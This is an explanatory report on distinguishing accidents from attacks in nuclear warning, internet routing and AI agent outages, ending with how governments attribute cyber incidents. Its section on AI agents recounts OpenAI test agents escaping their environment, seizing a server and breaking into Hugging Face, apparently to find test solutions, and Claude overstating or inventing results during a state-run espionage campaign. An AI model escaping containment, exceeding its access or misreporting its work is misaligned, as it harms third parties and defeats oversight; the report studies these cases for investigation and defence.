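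Those conditions can also change. In 1979, as planners added an option to launch missiles while under attack, Odom argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to support it, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Bruce Blair, a former missile officer turned critic of launch policy, thought the option weakened the safeguard of confirming an attack first. Scepticism can also lead officers to miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater doubted whether officers who had learned to recognise stray data would have coped if a real attack had followed some.

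### What carries over to outages

In the invented example, three vendors' agents read the same faulty status feed, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. SAC's false warnings in June 1980 also came through a single channel, from NORAD, but its officers could check the sensors directly. An agent that tested the cloud region itself at 14:00 would have found it working, so an independent check at that moment would have prevented the outage.

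By 14:50 an independent check would no longer have helped, because the region really was failing and the check would have confirmed it. A mass of missiles heading for a country is almost certainly an attack, but a failing service may have any of several causes. The official in A is in a position closer to that of the Russian officers of 1995, who had detected a real rocket and needed to know whose it was. Network logs, the vendors' records of what their agents did, and traces of intrusion can help establish a cause, but A's officials do not control most of this evidence and may not know whom to ask for it.

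An outage usually leaves more time than a missile warning, because no missile is due to land in half an hour. A government can wait days for engineers to find the cause, as the United States did after the Illinois pump failed. Leaders can still act too soon if they fear another attack or have already accused someone publicly. They also have less time if the fault affects nuclear forces, as one did in 2010, when the US Air Force lost contact with 50 of its missiles.

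The early warning officers also had practice recognizing ordinary false reports, because they evaluated a possible threat nearly twice a week and nearly always found a harmless explanation. Officials who assess a large outage during a stand-off may never have seen one before. Before June 1980, NORAD had a similar gap in its knowledge. It kept no record of the false data its own computers sent out, and its staff could only estimate that this happened two or three times a year.

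## How can a routing accident be told from a hijack?

Public archives keep many of the messages that networks send each other about routes, so anyone can look up how often a network has made the same mistake before. NORAD had no comparable record in 1980. The archives make routing the best-measured field for comparing accidents with malicious acts, though they rarely show what anyone intended.

### How a route leaks

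Each network on the internet belongs to one operator, such as a telephone company, a university or a cloud provider. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. A network sends its neighbours an announcement that names a block of addresses and lists the networks that traffic must cross to get there. This list is the path, and the network at its far end is the origin. The origin should be the holder of the addresses, but BGP does not check whether the path or the origin is correct.

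In a hypothetical example, North and South are large carrier networks and peers, meaning they exchange their customers' traffic without payment. Harbour is a local provider that pays both for access to the rest of the internet.

1. North announces its addresses to South and to Harbour. The path in both messages is "North".
2. South sends its traffic for those addresses straight to North.
3. Harbour should use North's route only for its own traffic. Because of a wrong setting, it also announces the route to South, with the path "Harbour, North".
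4. South now has two routes to North. Its routers choose the longer one, through Harbour, because carriers usually set them to prefer routes from paying customers.
5. South's traffic for North now runs through Harbour, whose links may be too small to carry it.

Harbour has broken the valley-free rule. A network may pass a customer's route to anyone, but it should pass a route from a provider or a peer only to its own customers. If networks follow this rule, traffic can climb from customer to provider, cross once between peers and descend to a customer, but it never goes down and then back up. In the example, it goes down from South to Harbour and back up to North.

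This is a route leak, meaning that an announcement has spread beyond the networks it was meant for. The path is unusual, but nothing in the announcement is false, because Harbour can reach North. If Harbour had instead announced North's addresses as its own, with the path "Harbour", that would be a false origin, which engineers often call a hijack even when it happens by mistake.

Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2016) sort route leaks into six types in *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks*, a reference document for network engineers. They write that leaks can be malicious but most often come from accidental misconfiguration.

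| Type | What the network does | What is wrong | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes one provider's route to another provider | Path | Telekom Malaysia's leak of about 179,000 address blocks |
| 2 | Passes one peer's route to another peer | Path | Leaks among very large carriers, which an automated monitor detected |
| 3 | Passes a provider's route to a peer | Path | Incidents from the same monitor |
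| 4 | Passes a peer's route to a provider | Path | Moratel's leak of Google's routes, which took Google's services offline |
| 5 | Announces another network's addresses as its own, though traffic may still reach the real holder | Origin | China Telecom, 2010 |
| 6 | Lets its internal routes escape | Scope | A leak of about 22,000 internal routes in August 2014 |

### Venezuela, 2 January 2026

Early on 3 January 2026 US forces attacked targets in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Within days Helton (2026), a security engineer, drew attention in *Radar #16* to a routing anomaly from the afternoon before the attacks. CANTV, the state telephone company, had taken routes from Sparkle, an Italian carrier, and passed them to GlobeNet, a Colombian one. The routes led to eight address blocks belonging to Dayco Telecom, a Caracas hosting company, and some of those addresses served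 banks and email systems.

Helton had grounds for suspicion, because a US general had told reporters that Cyber Command had helped clear the way for the operation, and anyone who controls a point on a route can in theory collect the traffic that crosses it. He acknowledged that such anomalies happen often, but the timing interested him.

Cloudflare, whose public monitoring data Helton had used, replied with a more ordinary explanation. Herdes, in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, counted eleven leaks by CANTV since the beginning of December. At about two a week, a leak on the day before the raid needed no special cause. CANTV was also one of Dayco's providers, so it already had a way to see Dayco's traffic without leaking routes.

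The path was odd for an interception because CANTV had listed its own network number on it nine times in a row. This technique, called prepending, makes a route look longer and therefore less attractive. GlobeNet's routers may have preferred the route anyway because CANTV was a paying customer, just as South preferred Harbour's. But an operator that wanted as much traffic as possible would have had no reason to lengthen the path. Helton also noticed the repetition and wondered whether the aim was to keep traffic away.

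Herdes's argument from timing is weaker. The leaks came in separate announcements about an hour apart, between 15:30 and 17:45 UTC, which fits a network with technical trouble. They also began more than twelve hours before the strikes, but that gap is weak evidence either way, because anyone gathering intelligence for a raid would do it beforehand.

Herdes suggested that CANTV's routers may have checked only whether an address block was on a list of its customers' blocks, not whether the route came directly from the customer. In that case, they would have passed on an indirect route when the direct one disappeared. He still wrote that it was "impossible to determine definitively" what had happened. A long record of leaks makes an accident more likely, but an intruder who wanted a hijack to look accidental might also choose a network that leaks often.

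Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, later re-examined the same messages. In *Ephemeral Leaks and Automated BGP Route Leak Detection*, he argues that many, perhaps most, of the leaks on Cloudflare's public monitor are brief by-products of normal routing. When a route disappears, routers try one alternative after another until they find one that works or run out. Some of those alternatives briefly break the valley-free rule, often without misdirecting any traffic. The monitor checks each message separately, so it reports a leak even if the route existed for less than a second, as in one of Madory's examples.

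In the Venezuelan case, one of Dayco's address blocks dropped out at about 15:35. As it came back, the leaked route through Sparkle appeared at GlobeNet for about 30 seconds before an older leaked route, through another of CANTV's providers, replaced it. CANTV was leaking routes, but the event Helton had highlighted was a brief variation on an existing leak. Helton had also pointed to a spike in announcements in the days before the raid. Madory uses a 2023 Australian outage to show that losing a route can trigger about ten times as many announcements as withdrawals, so an outage alone can cause a spike.

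Other measurements show little disruption to routing during the attack itself. Peirano, Faria and Acosta (2026), in *How Did the Internet Respond in Venezuela on 3 January?*, found that the number of Venezuelan address blocks visible to the rest of the internet fell by at most about 1.5 per cent that day. In Kentik's *After Maduro* (2026), Andrés Azpúrua, who runs a Venezuelan digital rights group, said that the power cuts in Caracas roughly matched physical damage to infrastructure, though he could not rule out cyber operations. This evidence does not settle whether the leak was an accident, because somebody could have used the leak to gather intelligence without breaking anything.

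### Pakistan and YouTube, 2008

On 24 February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), Pakistan Telecom set up its own machines with YouTube's addresses and announced a route to them instead of using a filter, the obvious method.

YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses, and Pakistan Telecom announced 256 of them. Routers choose the smallest block that contains the address they want, so they used the false route wherever it arrived. Pakistan Telecom's provider, PCCW, passed it on to the rest of the world. *Pakistan hijacks YouTube* (Brown, 2008) estimates that it reached a little more than two-thirds of the internet, and it spread in less than three minutes.

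RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reports that YouTube announced the same 256 addresses 80 minutes after the trouble began, which recovered only part of the traffic. Eleven minutes later YouTube announced them again as two blocks of 128, and routers that received these smaller blocks chose them over the false route. PCCW withdrew Pakistan Telecom's announcement just over two hours after the trouble began.

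Engineers disagreed that evening about whether the incident was deliberate. *YouTube IP Hijacking* (Popovitch, 2008) quotes one who thought it looked like a typing error and another who was sure it was a deliberate test. Brown attributes it to two errors: Pakistan Telecom announced a route that it had meant only for discarding traffic, and PCCW had no filter to stop it. Blocking YouTube inside Pakistan was deliberate, but blocking it elsewhere appears to have been an accident. An investigator who correctly found that somebody had acted on a government's orders could therefore easily have concluded, wrongly, that the wider outage was intended.

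### China Telecom, 2010

For about 18 minutes on 8 April 2010, a network belonging to the state-owned China Telecom announced some 50,000 address blocks held by other networks, including some of the US Department of Defense's. The incident drew wide attention only in November, when a US congressional commission reported that traffic to about 15 per cent of the internet's destinations had gone through China (quoted in Lawfare's *Cybersecurity and Rerouting of Internet Traffic to Chinese Servers*).

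Some coverage, such as *Internet traffic 'hijacked' to China servers, says US report* (2010), turned this into 15 per cent of all internet traffic. In *How did China Telecom Snag 15% of the Internet?*, van Beijnum points out that the figure counted address blocks, and some blocks attract far more traffic than others. Larry Wortzel, one of the commissioners, told reporters that nobody had established whether the diversion was intentional. China Telecom denied hijacking the traffic (TechNewsWorld, 2010).

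The diversion looked deliberate partly because so much of the traffic still reached its destination, as an eavesdropper would want. A network that announces other people's addresses by mistake usually cannot deliver the traffic it attracts, and users notice an outage. China Telecom had enough capacity to deliver much of it.

*Characterizing Large-scale Routing Anomalies*, by Hiran, Carlsson and Gill, shows how ordinary routing decisions can let misrouted traffic still reach its destination. In one case, AT&T accepted China Telecom's route because it was shorter. Level 3, another American carrier, ignored it because the addresses belonged to one of its own customers' networks. China Telecom could therefore pass AT&T's traffic to Level 3, which delivered it. This required no cooperation from either carrier and no planning by China Telecom.

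The choice of addresses also suggested an accident. More than 99 per cent of the announced blocks matched blocks already in circulation, as they would if a router had leaked part of its own table. A hijacker would have attracted more traffic by announcing smaller blocks, as Pakistan Telecom did unintentionally. The list also contained fewer American blocks than a random selection would have. But a spy could hide one target among 50,000, and Hiran and colleagues conclude that routing data alone cannot distinguish an accident from an attack.

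China Telecom was involved again in June 2019, when traffic for large mobile networks in Switzerland, the Netherlands and France ran through it, some of it for over two hours. According to APNIC's *Large European routing leak sends traffic through China Telecom* (2019), the leak began when Safe Host, a Swiss data-centre company, passed more than 70,000 routes to China Telecom in Frankfurt. China Telecom then announced them to the world. An analyst who started from where the traffic went would have looked for the first mistake at China Telecom instead of Safe Host.

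### Evidence from outside the routing system

Theft leaves a different kind of evidence. Suppose thieves want to rob the customers of an online currency wallet. They announce a small block of internet addresses containing the servers that translate the wallet's name into an address. They run false servers there that send visitors to a copy of the wallet's site, then use the passwords stolen on that site to empty accounts. A typing error could explain the false announcement, but not the copied site or the missing money. Espionage is harder to prove because an eavesdropper can pass the traffic along, leaving the victims with nothing to report.

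The best evidence of an accident also comes from outside the routing system, usually from the operator. Cloudflare itself leaked routes less than three weeks after the Venezuelan anomaly. Herdes and Strickx (2026) explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that an automated tool deleted references to a data centre in Bogotá from the rules on a router in Miami. The rules then accepted every internal route, and the router announced those routes to Cloudflare's providers and peers. For 25 minutes the router drew in traffic meant for other networks, and at the peak it discarded about 12 gigabits a second. Outsiders could see the leak, including routes to Meta's addresses, in the public archives, but Cloudflare could explain it because it had a record of the change and of the engineer who reversed it.

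### What signed records can prove

RPKI, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, lets the holder of an address block sign a record naming the network entitled to originate it. A router that performs origin validation compares each announcement with that record and can reject a mismatch. Such a record for YouTube's addresses would have let routers reject Pakistan Telecom's announcement, but in 2008 European network operators were still discussing the idea. Origin validation would have made no difference in Venezuela, where Dayco was the true origin and only the path was wrong.

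Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) is a draft standard for checking the path a route has taken. Each network signs a list of its providers. In the three-network example, North would declare that it has none. If South then received a route through North from its customer Harbour, North's declaration would show that Harbour was not entitled to pass the route upwards, and South would reject it. According to Herdes, the same check would have stopped the Venezuelan leak, with Sparkle in North's position, GlobeNet in South's and CANTV in Harbour's.

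Neither measure can show intent. A failed check proves only that an announcement conflicts with a signed record, which can result from a hijack, a typing error or an outdated record. A malicious announcement can also pass origin validation, which examines only the end of the path, so an attacker can put the correct origin there and invent the rest. ASPA makes that harder, but a network can still spy on traffic it legitimately carries, as CANTV could with Dayco's. Wide use of these measures would still help investigators, because if routers rejected most accidental leaks, an anomaly that spread anyway would be more suspicious than it is now.

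### Which clues carry over to other outages

The most useful clue is how often the same fault has happened before. Herdes could count CANTV's leaks because the routing messages are public. The official in A's capital has no similar public record of agent failures to search.

Asking who gains is less helpful in a stand-off, because a rival gains from almost any failure. B benefits if A's tankers cannot sail, whoever caused it. Asking whether the method suits the aim is more revealing. The prepending, for example, did not suit an eavesdropper. An attacker who wanted to stop the tankers did not need to stop shops from taking cards as well, though it might have done so as cover.

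Timing is most informative when the event is rare. CANTV leaked routes so often that a leak would probably have occurred within a few days of the US raid whatever its date. Payments, cloud computing and freight seldom fail together, so their failure within an hour looks more like a plan, but the failures were not independent because all three services had moved their work to the same region.

Duration can separate Madory's momentary leaks from leaks that move traffic, but it does little to separate accidents from attacks. Cloudflare's leak lasted 25 minutes and Pakistan Telecom's two hours, mainly because engineers needed that long to find and stop them, and a thief might need no longer than that to steal something. What happens after someone removes the apparent cause can be more informative, though it can also mislead. In the invented example, the overload outlasted the faulty status feed,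 and A's official could easily take that as a sign of a persistent attacker.

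## How would an AI agent failure differ from a deliberate attack?

When AI agents fail together, nobody has chosen a target or intended the result, as an attacker would. Outsiders may still see several services go down at once, repeated attempts, and traffic that looks coordinated. To tell such a failure from an attack, an investigator needs to know how agents produce these patterns and who keeps the records that would reveal them.

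### How agents fail together

Suppose a supplier updates a model that runs agents at a hundred companies, and the new version confuses the day and the month in dates. Payment, booking and stock agents at all hundred companies make the same mistake on the same morning, which looks planned to anyone who sees only the failures. Hammond and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a model update accidentally cuts off a vast number of the agents and applications that depend on it. Having a second agent check the first gives little protection if both use the same model. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), such agents share blind spots and are less able to correct a faulty input.

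If a fault in a shared AI model makes several companies fail together, they will have that model in common and perhaps little else. This pattern points towards an accident but does not prove it, because an attacker who had tampered with the supplier's software would affect the same companies.

Agents that run on different models can also fail together if they react to the same signal. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume was almost eight times the previous day's level. Hammond and colleagues report that, according to later studies, high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. They add that programs with similar strategies can destabilise a market if they all sell in response to the same signal. In the invented example, the three vendors' agents similarly reacted to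 the same status feed.

Agents can also undo one another's work. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which three agents respond to a slow database. One doubles the database's capacity. Another, meant to save money, detects spare capacity and starts merging machines. The third sends more traffic through the database. Two minutes later the database is down, and no agent's log contains an error, because each did what its designers intended. Engineers in the scenario need three days to work out what happened. An investigator who expects a fault to leave an error message might well suspect that somebody had tampered with the logs.

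Another mechanism is the retry storm, the pile-up of repeated requests that kept the cloud region overloaded in the invented example. The agents in that example made up to four attempts per request, but real systems can make many more because a request often passes through several layers of software that each retry on their own. In an example from the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), three layers that each make three attempts turn one request into as many as 27. Agents are especially prone to retry storms because they make many calls for each task. If each call fails 2 per cent of the time, a task with ten calls has an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure.

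From outside, a retry storm, in which software keeps resending failed requests, looks like a flood of traffic sent to knock a service offline. The service's operator can see more, because a retried request is a copy of a real one. If most of the traffic is repeated requests from known customers, an accident becomes more likely, although an attacker who controlled those customers' accounts could produce the same pattern.

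Agents also pass errors to one another. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues had one language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well a model could answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite, although nobody had tried to mislead. Agents may also reinforce a shared error, and *From Spark to Fire* (2026) warns that this makes them more confident in the wrong conclusion when there is no outside check.

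### Finding the step that went wrong

A failure often becomes visible far from its cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs and finds a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and passed it to another, which acted on it. In 26 runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed.

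Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, look for the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose one agent misreads a price, a second copies it into an order, and a third submits the order, which the seller rejects. The rejection appears at the third agent, but the decisive error is the first agent's misreading. Their method traces the failure back through the steps that used one another's information, and separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an action that isn't working. It then uses a language model to judge which repair would have prevented the failure. The method scored about three to four percentage points higher than the best earlier results on a standard test.

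Automated tools for diagnosing agent failures still miss most decisive errors. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the responsible component and the decisive step in each. An automated investigator with the full record, including every input, output and tool call, identified the right component 65.9 per cent of the time and the right step 30.3 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the system's configuration, those figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent. Letting an investigator rerun the system to test possible causes raised accuracy on the step only to 33.3 per cent. The experts did not always agree at first either, especially about the step.

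Those conditions were favourable because each run came from one system, the failure was already known, and nobody was hiding anything. A company whose service has failed under somebody else's agents usually sees only the requests that reached its own machines, which show less than the agents' outputs would.

Even a company with full access to its own records may give a disputed account of a failure. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, one of which blocked checkout and account access for six hours. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents pointed to a "trend of incidents" involving changes engineers had made with AI's help. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI tools directly and that the root cause was an engineer's action, not faulty AI-written code. Nobody had attacked Amazon, but an outside government trying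 to learn whether AI had caused the outages would have had two different answers from the same company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of AI agents carrying out what looked like an attack without an attacker directing them. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent had inferred that the company might host the test's solutions. The table shows what each company knew, based mainly on OpenAI's later technical report.

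| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity in the research network. Responders trace it to a cyber test and advise that the test can continue. |
| 4 to 7 July | | Heavy agent activity takes an internal software server offline. Responders find a break-in, close it and resume the tests. |
| 9 to 13 July | Intruders are active and reach its production systems. | The tests continue. |
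| 16 July | It announces an intrusion by autonomous agents running on an unknown model. | |
| 17 July | | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data are affected. |
| 19 July | | An alert reveals unusual account activity. Nobody yet links it to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | It recognises stolen credentials that OpenAI has found. | It concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
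| 21 July | | It announces that its models were involved. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 got much of the incident right. It described a swarm of autonomous agents, apparently running on software for security research, and admitted that the company did not know which model was behind them. It suggested that someone might have defeated the safeguards on a commercial model or used an unrestricted model whose files anyone can download. Both explanations assumed an outside attacker, and the notice said the intrusion matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. It did not mention the possibility that a company was testing its own model. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as most victims would.

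Much of the evidence fitted a hostile operation. A company that stores AI models and data is an obvious target for spies. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, two-thirds of which took place on a Saturday and Sunday, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Attackers might expect fewer people to be watching then, but automated tests also run at weekends. The first notice mentioned decoy activity, which implies that somebody wanted to mislead investigators. But Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* reports that most of the actions failed, so some apparent decoys may have been failures.

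Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulated the result. This was evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur would have had no reason to do that every time, though a spy might, since damage attracts attention.

OpenAI discovered the connection almost by accident on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own evidence.

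The server's name alone would not have proved who was responsible. Somebody could have broken into OpenAI and worked from there, as the intruders of 1998 had done with Emirnet, or could have planted the name as a false flag. Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in, but only OpenAI's records could show which test the agents were running, what instructions they had and whether any person had told them to attack.

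OpenAI's outage on 4 July shows that an organisation can have records of an incident and still not recognise their significance. Sustained agent activity had overloaded the server, which looks like an accident, but responders found that agents had also taken administrator control of it. In June, responders had already noticed agents using the server to exchange messages, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of this at the time. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within a week. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

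It took seven days after the intrusion ended to discover its source, even though both companies were willing to talk. Their explanations then kept changing. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that their first accounts of how the intruders got in were materially different. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account of which third parties were involved as late as 30 July.

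Most of what the public knows about intent comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised scepticism about the company's first account until somebody corroborated it, because such disclosures also advertise a model's capabilities. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. OpenAI later had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behaviour.

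### Agents working for a state

Ten months before the Hugging Face intrusion, other agents broke into companies on human orders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

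The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, peaking at several operations a second, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one sequence the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. A victim would have seen the hours of automated activity but not the human review, so traces of an AI agent do not rule out state involvement.

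Mistakes don't rule out a deliberate attack either. When one group used Claude in its attacks, Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. A victim who saw an intruder repeatedly trying useless passwords could have mistaken this for a malfunctioning program. The group also relied mostly on public security tools, so its software would not have revealed who was responsible.

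Anthropic could see more than the victims because the attackers were using its service. It could see that the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented each task as routine, without the context that would have revealed its purpose. Over ten days it mapped the operation, closed accounts as it identified them and told affected organisations where appropriate. Its logs could show that people were in charge, but proving who commands a group usually takes evidence from outside the model's logs. SecureWorld (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" that those people worked for China, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published its evidence.

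If every large developer searched its logs after a suspected attack and found nothing, an accident with a commercial agent would be less likely, but the search would do little to identify who was responsible. A group could have run a downloadable model on its own machines, and no developer would have any record of the operation.

### What each clue suggests

Investigators can compare the evidence from an outage or intrusion with what they would expect from an AI agent failure and from a deliberate attack. The table omits crime because criminals often leave the same traces as a state, apart from a demand for money.

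| Clue | Accident | Agents acting without orders | State operation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | Victims share a supplier, a model or a data feed | The target holds something useful for the agents' task | The target has military or intelligence value | Hugging Face fitted both of the last two; tampering with a supplier also hits all its customers |
| Timing | Follows an update, a fault or a surge in demand | Follows the start of a task or test | Matches a political or military event, or a time when few staff are working | Ordinary failures also happen during crises and at weekends |
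| Persistence | The same requests repeat until the load falls or somebody stops them | Agents try many routes until the task ends or somebody stops them | Intruders keep quiet access and return after removal | Overload can outlast its cause; OpenAI's agents found a new way out three days after staff shut down the server they had taken over |
| Tools reused | Ordinary business software and valid accounts | Public tools and test software | Malware or servers from the state's earlier operations | GTG-1002 used mostly public tools; others can copy a state's malware |
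| Concealment | None | Incidental, such as unusual channels that get around a restriction | False identities, deleted records, planted evidence | Failed attempts can look like decoys; agents may also remove their traces |
| Who gains | Nobody by design | Nobody, though the agents may score better on a task | A state whose aims the damage serves | Rivals gain from most accidents |
| Developer-side logs | Normal tasks, with failures repeated or passed on | Unauthorised actions that no person requested | People choose targets and approve steps | Operators can disguise their purpose; a state may run its own model and leave the developer nothing |

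Most of these clues are more useful for telling an accident from a break-in than for identifying who ordered a break-in. The developer's logs are the exception, because they can contain the instructions.

In the invented example, an official in A should first ask whether anybody broke in. By 15:00, the cloud provider could report that it had found no sign of an intruder and that most of the traffic was repeated requests from paying customers. That would suggest an accident, although a few hours is a short time to look for an intruder. The provider would not be able to explain why three vendors' agents had all moved at 14:00. Each vendor would have to search its own logs, and none would yet have a reason to.

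### Records that would help

An identifier attached to each agent would shorten the search, and adding one is ordinary engineering inside a single company. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same credential for the server that failed in July, so a request made with it showed that an agent had sent it but not which one. The company stopped giving that credential to new research work on 5 and 6 July, after the outage. The systems that Chen and colleagues studied record an identifier for every agent and every step.

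Identifiers that an outside company could read would do more, but no such scheme yet covers agents in general. In the invented example, the cloud provider could have read three vendors' names in the flood of requests and telephoned them before anyone blamed B. Identifiers would help less with break-ins, because an attacker would remove or forge them. The agents that entered Hugging Face also used other people's credentials, so a label tied to their own accounts would not have identified them. Identifiers are mainly useful for recognising accidents, which still matters if accidents are what governments risk mistaking for attacks.

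Developers already keep logs, and both the Hugging Face and GTG-1002 investigations depended on them. *The Crowd in the Machine* supports a common duty to preserve logs and open them to outside investigators, but this is still only a proposal. To be useful, the duty would have to cover agents' inputs as well as their outputs. When Chen and colleagues withheld only the inputs, accuracy in finding the decisive step fell from about 30 per cent to 19 per cent. But inputs also contain customers' private data, so companies and customers have good reasons to resist keeping them for long.

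How long a company keeps its logs matters too. OpenAI's agents first tried to get around their restrictions on 8 May, 73 days before the company connected them to Hugging Face. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, investigators would have lost the records of those first attempts.

Investigators also have to be able to combine logs from different companies. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* explains that Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion partly from records the agent had left on an outside code-running service. Nobody had arranged for that service to keep evidence for Hugging Face. OpenAI says it is also centralising its incident response, which addresses the other weakness in July, when people who had seen the evidence did not explain its meaning to the leaders who needed it.

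Responders also need a model that will help them read the logs. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work because the evidence consisted of real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The company says this let it analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days and kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. SANS Internet Storm Center advises other organisations to keep a local model ready and to test their tools on real malicious files before they need them.

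Responders can do this today without waiting for new rules. According to The Record, OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters, but only after the incident, which was too late to help during it. A government that suspected China might hesitate to rely on a Chinese model's reading of the evidence, even if it ran the model on its own computers, and would want to check it with a second model from another country. People would still have to examine both models' conclusions, because automated investigators find the decisive step less than a third of the time, even with complete records.

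## How do governments decide who was behind a cyber incident?

OpenAI could recognise its own agents because it held their logs. A government investigating an attack on another organisation's network rarely has such records. Its analysts start with the traces the intruder left, compare them with intelligence from other sources and consider who would have wanted the result. Political leaders then decide whether to publish the analysts' judgement.

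In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that attribution is a process of reducing uncertainty, and reject the common view that it is a technical puzzle analysts either solve or fail to solve. In their account, investigators work at three levels: how the intruder worked, what the operation as a whole consisted of, and who was responsible and why. The effort a government puts into attribution depends on what is at stake, so two governments can reach findings of very different quality about similar intrusions.

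### From traces to a name

The attribution of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures went through each step. On 24 November, malware wiped many of the company's computers, and the intruders later published its emails and unreleased films.

The FBI publicly blamed North Korea on 19 December, relying mostly on technical evidence. The malware shared code and deletion methods with programs the bureau had already linked to North Korea, and it contained internet addresses that North Korean machines had contacted. Many security researchers were unconvinced, because hackers copy code from one another and several groups can use the same hijacked server.

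The government also had intelligence that it did not publish. In January 2015 the FBI director, James Comey, said the intruders had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections, exposing IP addresses that only North Korea used. The New York Times reported that month that the US National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. If that report was right, officials had good reason to be more confident than their critics and not to explain why.

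North Korea also had a possible motive, since Sony was about to release a comedy about killing the country's leader. But in the first known message to Sony's executives, the senders asked for money and did not mention the film, so motive alone could not show who was responsible.

### Low, moderate and high confidence

US intelligence agencies attach one of three confidence levels to a judgement. The assessment they published in January 2017 on Russian interference in the US election defines them roughly as follows:

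- High confidence means that good information from several sources supports the judgement. It can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is too weak or too little corroborated for a higher rating.
- Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or doubtful, or that the sources may be unreliable.

These levels describe the evidence. Analysts use a separate scale for probability, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. Under the directive that sets their analytic standards, US intelligence analysts must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A low-confidence judgement that B attacked A does not mean that B is probably innocent, since B may be the best guess that thin evidence allows.

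Agencies can also have different levels of confidence in the same judgement. In 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances of election, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

### Months of investigation, hours to decide

The table shows how long governments took to blame a state publicly for four well-known operations. NotPetya was destructive malware that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. In the SolarWinds case, spies hid their code in an update to network-management software that many US agencies used.

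| Incident | Starting date | Public attribution | Days | Confidence stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 24 November 2014, attack | 19 December 2014: the United States blames North Korea | 25 | None at first; "very high" from the FBI director in January |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017, attack | 15 February 2018: Britain and the United States blame Russia's military | 233 | "Almost certainly" (Britain); none (United States) |
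| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020, disclosure | 15 April 2021: the United States blames Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 | High |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022, attack | 10 May 2022: the EU, Britain, the United States and others blame Russia | 75 | "Almost certain" (Britain); none (EU, United States) |

The quickest of these took 25 days. In the invented example, an hour after the payments stopped, A's leaders are asking who attacked them.

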